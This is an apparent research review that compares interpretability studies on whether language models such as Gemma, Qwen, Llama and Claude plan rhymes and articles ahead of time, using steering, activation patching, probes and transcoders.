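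v = 1.5 × (average state for "-ight" lines − average state for "-ing" lines)

and added v at a single token, in one layer, while the model read a new "-ing" line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in every model. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed, and only the models worst at rhyming fell well short. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models as small as 1 billion parameters.

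The redirected rhyme alone doesn't support that conclusion. Steering at "wing" may make the model treat the first line as ending in an "-ight" word. A model that improvises, and looks back for the rhyme only at the end of the second line, would then also write "light". The words before the rhyme are better evidence.

### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues tested this by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the same model to fill in the missing word. One fragment, "And stood for years, enduring every", had originally ended in "trick". Without the first line, the model had no reason to rhyme, so it would produce a rhyming word more often than chance only if the rest of the second line led up to one. All the models produced rhyming words more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme almost as reliably as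 unsteered lines led to the original one.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about the Qwen-3 family. They tested their two conditions, forward and backward planning, separately. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and boosted the rhyme features from a different couplet. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the second line then ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This effect is fairly strong, since even the 14-billion-parameter model normally completed only about 60% of its rhymes.

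The middle of the line changed too, but not in a way that prepared for the new ending. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, and again steered the model towards the new rhyme. The model was equally likely to produce that rhyme after either line. Without steering, the model returned to the original rhyme after the altered line in nearly 60% of cases.

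A line can do better than chance in the first of these tests even if only the last word or two before the gap suit the rhyme. To pass the second, the altered line has to suit the new rhyme better than a line written for another rhyme does. A model that starts preparing for the rhyme only near the end of the line could therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

Evidence from inside the models fits this explanation. In Qwen-3 14B, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active partway through the second line. They make the model attend to the end of the first line, from which it retrieves the rhyme sound. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced the rhyme to two attention heads, units within the attention layers that each move information between positions. These heads read from the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they mostly affect the output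 near that line's end. Copying only these two heads' activity from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in four couplets.

Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features that prepare for a short phrase, such as a "say night" feature that is active before the model writes "in the night". When they activated such features in children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream". But these features appeared in a small minority of couplets, and the effect was sensitive to steering strength.

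### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Planning one word ahead is easier to test. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues with "an accountant". The model has to choose the article before it writes the noun that determines it. Every model usually wrote "a" where "a" was correct. Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest models always wrote "a".

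In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" promote features for saying "an". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the activity of the noun features by five made "an" much more likely. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features and repeated the intervention. The noun features therefore seem to work partly through the article features, as the attribution graph indicated, rather than only by promoting "an" directly.

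Hanna and Ameisen found the same mechanism in the 14-billion-parameter model on a second task, in which the model is given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and should continue "is 1". This addresses the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and plans nothing, because "is 1" is hardly a stock phrase. Smaller models could do the subtraction but still produced sentences like "there are 1 dog", so being able to compute the later word was not enough for them to produce the right earlier one.

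Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on 23 models. In all of them, steering towards a noun such as "heart" instead of "eye" made the model write "a" more often and "an" less often. But they measured whether steering changed the article, which is easier than choosing the right article without help. Their averaged steering direction might also contain a preference for the article itself, a possibility that Hanna and Ameisen's freezing test addresses more directly. Both results can be true if the mechanism exists in weak form well before it becomes reliable, as the Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters suggest. These models have features for the planned noun, and boosting them helps, but far fewer of the features are active when the models get "an" wrong.

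### Information at the newline that most models don't use

In Haiku, the planned words were represented at the newline. Maar and colleagues could also steer the rhyme from there, but the effect was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The other models might have no information about the rhyme at the newline, or they might have it and not use it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

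They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word from the model's state at the newline, about eight tokens before the model would write it. Probes looking eight tokens ahead did much better on couplets than on ordinary text, where they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the largest model of each family, the newline probe also clearly beat a probe placed on the first token of the second line, although that token is closer to the rhyme. The newline therefore holds information about the rhyme in these models.

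A probe could succeed, however, just because the newline's state contains a copy of the word before it. If the first line ends in "fright", that copy makes "night" a good guess, whether or not the model uses it. Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching on pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While the model processed the "fright" line, they replaced its state at one token with the state from the "fear" line, then counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear".

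Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the newline. Patching a single layer there redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In the early layers, patching the last word of the first line worked and patching the newline did not, but around layer 30 of 62 this reversed. By then the model had apparently moved the rhyme information to the newline and was reading it from there. Patching all layers at once shows how unusual this model is:

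| Model | Rhyme redirected from the last word | Rhyme redirected from the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten other models, patching the newline never redirected more than 7% of the rhymes. So in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can read the coming rhyme at the newline, but the models use the earlier rhyme word to produce it.

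Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads. They ran the "fright" line with only the state at its last word replaced, and recorded these heads' outputs at the newline. When they inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run, 57% of the rhymes changed, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's whole state at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

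The patching experiment used only five pairs of lines, and the success rate at the best layer varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. A separate steering test with much more data found the same pattern in the largest model of each family, so the difference between the models is probably real. But Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, so their result doesn't show whether Gemma-3-27B has chosen a particular word at the newline or only a sound, or whether it adapts the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues provide some evidence on the last point. When they steered this model at the newline, its lines led up to the new rhyme about as well as when they steered at the last word.

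An unused newline also doesn't rule out planning, because Llama-3.1-70B could form a plan at the last word of the first line and read it from there. Patching that word can't show whether it does, because patching replaces the information about the original word along with any plan.

### What happens in very small models

Jacopin looked for the newline mechanism in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using openly available transcoders. In the main experiment, the model read three lines of a poem and wrote the fourth. To steer the rhyme, Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme and injected a feature for a different word at the newline. The experiment produced 8,640 lines, a quarter of them without steering for comparison.

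The steering strongly affected the next word but had no clear effect on the rhyme. When Jacopin injected "around" into Gemma 2 2B and suppressed the expected rhyme, 703 of 720 lines began with "around". A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme. The number of lines ending on the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but some of these just repeated the injected word at the end. Without those, the count rose from 17 to 23, which could easily be chance.

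Jacopin then tried patching, which doesn't depend on finding the right features. Jacopin took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and replaced the newline's state in one with the state from the other, at every layer. The rhyme followed the patch in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline. That difference could be chance, though the experiment was large enough to detect redirection if it had occurred in about 1.4% of lines. The newline's state differed between the two poems, so it contained some information about the preceding word, but as in most of Ma and Rui's models, this information had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

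The patching result covers only Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely in this kind of poem to be a useful test. An earlier version of Jacopin's paper concluded that the small models improvise, but reviewers objected that failing to find a plan doesn't prove this. Jacopin now says only that the tests did not find a plan, and does not claim to have refuted the Haiku result.

### Rhymes in newer Claude models

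Anthropic's 2026 papers contain two more rhyme experiments, which use different methods on the same family of models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another copy to reconstruct the state from the description. When they applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 at the newline of the carrot couplet, the description mentioned both "rabbit" and "habit". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, warns that such descriptions can be wrong, and this one quotes a sentence about a white jacket that isn't in the prompt.

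The researchers therefore tested the description by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into internal states, and steered the model along the difference. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit often failed, and some outputs were barely coherent. Replacing the newline's state outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it made Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently write "mouse". The Haiku result supports the original finding because it points to the same newline without relying on a transcoder.

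The Opus result is weaker evidence of planning, even apart from its success rate. The couplet had been public since March 2025, and without steering, Opus 4.6 wrote exactly the same second line as Haiku had. It may have been recalling a published example.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, whose default model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes the other experiment, which used a new couplet with the first line "The soldier marched into the night". The direction for "fight" was already active at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light".

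Like "rabbit" and "habit", the two words share a rhyme sound, so the model must have represented a particular word, and that word influenced the one before it. By contrast, the rhyme features that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3 represent sounds, with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. A model with only those features can prepare to rhyme but can't aim for a particular word. The soldier couplet is only one example, though. The researchers also made the swap at every token, so the result doesn't show that the newline matters in this model.

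### Size, training and the quality of the tools

Model size explains some of the differences. Probes find more information at the newline in larger models across all three of Ma and Rui's families, and "an" becomes reliable only in a fairly large Qwen-3 model. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times the size of the models in the newline tests. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma 2 9B can be steered from the newline while Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost eight times larger, can't.

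Tokenization doesn't explain it either. Qwen and Llama merge the comma and newline at the end of a line into one token, while Gemma keeps them separate, which might make the newline a more convenient place to store information. But Gemma-3-12B tokenizes text the same way as Gemma-3-27B and doesn't use the newline.

Training may matter too. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models trained further to follow instructions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining gives only a weak incentive to plan because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies the correct "an". In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own text and is scored on the result, so a badly prepared ending can lower its score. None of the four studies tested this idea directly.

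The transcoders are another source of disagreement. Jacopin's had at most 2.5 million features, while Haiku's had 30 million. Jacopin also found features differently, by searching for those that directly promote rhyming words. In Haiku, such features, including the "say rabbit" group, were separate from the planned-word features at the newline. Steering the newline with the wrong kind of feature could therefore fail even if the model had a plan there, so the patching test is the stronger part of Jacopin's evidence.

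The same experiments show how much steering results depend on choices that papers often leave unexplained. The best steering strength varied from 1 to 25 between combinations of model and transcoder. In one small Qwen model, injecting one feature raised the target word's probability to 3.5 times its baseline, while injecting another raised it to 33,860 times. Even the larger increase left the probability below 1%, so a ratio alone can be misleading. Jacopin therefore criticises Lindsey and colleagues for relying on hand-picked features, as well as for omitting the steering strength and using only one poem in their position test.

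These criticisms mainly weaken the finding that steering Haiku worked only at the newline, since a badly chosen feature or strength can easily hide an effect at other positions. It is harder to see how a poor choice would make a model rewrite a line to suit a particular word that comes several tokens later. The same doubt applies to Jacopin's own failures to steer from the newline, but not to the patching result.

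Jacopin does not establish how large a model must be to show the whole Haiku result, including features for particular words at the newline. Gemma 2 9B is the smallest model in these studies with a pronounced newline effect, but the main experiments on it steered between rhyme sounds, not between words that share a sound, such as "fight" and "light".
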